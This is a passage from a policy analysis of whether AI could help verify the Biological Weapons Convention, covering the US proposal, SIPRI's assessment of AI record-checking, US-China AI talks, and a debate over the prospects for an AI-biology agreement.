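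So far, these talks neither confirm nor refute the fifth prediction. Negotiators have made progress on verification by postponing its hardest question, which is who may enter which building. The prediction would not really be tested until the new group had to decide that. If the report fails in December, sanctions and procedure will be more likely causes than inspections.

### What the United States has said about AI verification

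On September 23, 2025, President Trump promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would organize other countries to enforce the BWC, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." The promise was surprising because the United States had ended the 2001 talks. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised BWC members to spend less time analyzing the proposal's details and more time using the political opening.

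Trump gave few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that he spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that the White House published no plan. The United States submitted no working paper on it to the Working Group that December. Instead, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested using AI to help governments fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and trace outbreaks, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. On verification itself, he called for "new thinking" and didn't mention AI. In the discussion afterward, the American speakers sidestepped questions about how anyone would test such a system or maintain trust in it.

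Most of DiNanno's ideas are sensible, but they would help governments carry out the treaty at home, not check on a rival. By August 2026, the American contribution on verification that CBW Events recorded was a set of questions about the words "legally binding". If the administration had a worked-out system, it would presumably have been presenting it by then.

### What AI could check

*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is the most detailed public study of the practical uses. It mainly covers how a government or company could use AI to review its own records. These uses would have obvious gaps if a government were trying to deceive a rival.

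| Records | What AI could flag | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory logs | Unusual withdrawals of samples, or supplies that don't fit the approved experiment | Work that never enters the logs |
| Export licenses | Products in the wrong category, or buyers with suspicious connections | Equipment that a country makes for itself |
| Yearly declarations | A laboratory that appears one year and vanishes the next | Sites that a government never declared |
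| Publications and satellite images | New buildings, or a sudden change in research topics | What the work is for |

The obvious first step is to get more BWC members to file their annual declarations. Only 60 of the 189 members have filed every year since 2020. Another 76 filed in some of those years and 53 in none, including 35 that have never filed since the system began in 1987. Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to a shortage of staff and time rather than to political resistance. AI could gather the necessary facts from different ministries' files, draft the form and flag contradictions with the previous year's, though nobody has yet used it for this. If more countries filed, a missing declaration would at least look more suspicious.

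Export control is further along. Australia's defense department has a chatbot that answers exporters' questions about its rules, and South Korea has used AI to help sort nuclear exports. But when people gave general-purpose chatbots a control list and a product description, the chatbots often misclassified the product, because the lists are full of conditions and exceptions. That was in early 2026, and newer models may well do better. Some companies avoid this problem with tools that take the scientist through a series of questions and pass difficult cases to a specialist.

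Pattern-finding software could also find things that people miss. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. An AI system could monitor thousands of fields at once for similar drops in publishing. But biologists stop publishing for many reasons, including a new patent or a job at a drug company, so the system would raise a lot of false alarms.

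Suppose 10,000 laboratories could do weapons work and five of them secretly do. A very good detection system that flagged 90 percent of the guilty laboratories and 1 percent of the innocent ones would produce about 104 alarms, of which four or five would be correct. An intelligence agency would find a list that short very useful, but more than 95 percent of the accusations a diplomat based on it would be wrong.

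To tell the correct alarms from the false ones, someone has to visit, ask questions and judge intent. AI can't infer intent from a record, because a scientist testing whether a germ defeats a vaccine writes down much the same thing whether the aim is a better vaccine or a weapon. The BWC also has no body that could receive an AI system's findings, let the accused country contest them and decide what to do. Smith and colleagues warn that without one, AI could deepen disagreements. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that the American proposal can't create a verification system that members haven't agreed to, though it could help them compare information.

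Another tool in the SIPRI study may do more than AI to ease the secrecy problem. A laboratory can turn each day's records into a short code, or digital fingerprint, and store it in a ledger that nobody can secretly change. The records stay private. If a question arises later, the laboratory shows an inspector the relevant page, and the inspector checks that it produces the same code. This reveals much less than an open-ended inspection would. But a matching code proves only that nobody altered the page afterward, and a dishonest scientist could still have written a false entry.

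### Computing sites are easier to count

Limits on the most advanced AI look easier to check, because satellites can see the large data centers where developers train it. Two countries that wanted to cap AI development could start by exchanging lists of these sites.

Such a count would show the most AI training a country could do, but inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing. Although that is hard, checking for biological weapons is harder. Biology's nearest equivalents to large computing sites are the few dozen laboratories built for the most dangerous germs. A weapons program doesn't have to use one, because scientists can grow anthrax in much simpler facilities.

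The visibility of large computing sites would do little to help an agreement on AI in biology. Biological AI models generally need far less computing power than the largest language models, and anyone can download some of the best ones, so a treaty that counted large data centers could miss them completely. Negotiators would have to rely on checking laboratories, DNA orders and the behavior of people, an approach on which the BWC has made no progress since 2001.

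### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but it isn't clear that they have talked about biology. On the day of the summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged them to start work on AI and biological weapons. After the summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

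The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower agreement, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government has announced a matching commitment on biology.

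An incident channel could still be useful. If Chinese officials found that someone had used an American model to plan a biological attack, they would know whom to call. But calls might go unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials also refused to discuss suspected BWC violations in 2021 and 2022. A channel is most likely to work when both countries think the danger comes from someone else.

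Unofficial talks have gone further. Experts from 13 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, take part in a dialogue that set up a working group on AI and biology in May 2024. Its members have since met in Geneva and Shanghai to work on proposals for governments. In March 2024, leading Western and Chinese AI scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on a list of "red lines" for AI, including one on AI help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. None of these people can commit a government, but they can give diplomats wording to use. The dispute over the Tianjin guidelines shows how easily diplomats can remove it.

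### Is an agreement on AI and biological weapons realistic?

Lewis thinks that calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". He says the parties to an agreement would have to share a sense of danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agree that the danger calls for action. There would also have to be few of them, because each additional country makes a deal harder. That rules out starting at the United Nations, but if only the United States and China made a deal, Russia, Europe and perhaps India would soon ask to join.

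Lewis finds none of this in place. China worries that others will turn AI into a weapon but seems to believe that it can manage the risk without slowing down. It might also enter talks to hold the United States back. In past talks on conventional arms, he says, China proposed limits that would have covered American weapons but not its own. He also doubts the urgency, because AI makes it easier to design a biological weapon but not much easier to use one without infecting one's own side.

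Some of his evidence is weak. His claim that nobody has used a biological weapon except in two small terrorist attacks omits Japan's attacks on Chinese cities and the anthrax letters of 2001. He also wrote in August, before China agreed to a dialogue on AI. But his main argument doesn't depend on either point. Without a shared fear, governments have little reason to accept the intrusion that a serious agreement would require.

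Supporters of cooperation reply that the United States and China should already share the fear, since germs cross borders and COVID-19 harmed both countries. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, calls AI in biology a "rare opportunity" for the two to agree on common rules, because freely available models pose a shared danger. A terrorist could secretly adapt such a model, and the resulting outbreak might reach Beijing as easily as Washington. Goldsmith wants the United States to build a better system for detecting biological threats, be willing to exchange intelligence with China, and seek common standards for laboratories that make biological material to order.

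The pandemic is a weaker argument for cooperation than it seems, because a shared disaster doesn't produce a shared fear if each side blames the other. The United States and China both went through it, but each accused the other of causing it, and the United States then left the World Health Organization.

The Cold War offers a better precedent. In 1958, the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, and it later donated well over a billion doses of vaccine. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, ran the successful campaign for the World Health Organization during its decisive years. This is strong evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate against a disease that threatens both. But the Soviet military was secretly turning smallpox into a weapon during those same years, and the campaign did not reveal this.

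Lewis and Goldsmith are largely arguing about different agreements. Lewis is right that a treaty limiting what governments themselves do with AI in biology is far off, because no one could check it and at least one party would expect the others to cheat. But cooperation against terrorists is much easier, as Goldsmith rightly argues. If China makes its DNA companies screen their orders, terrorists will find it harder to buy a dangerous sequence there, whether or not the United States does the same. Screening would therefore be worthwhile even without inspectors, and neither country would have to wait for a summit to act. China could adopt a national screening policy, which it still lacks, and Congress could extend the American policy to private customers.
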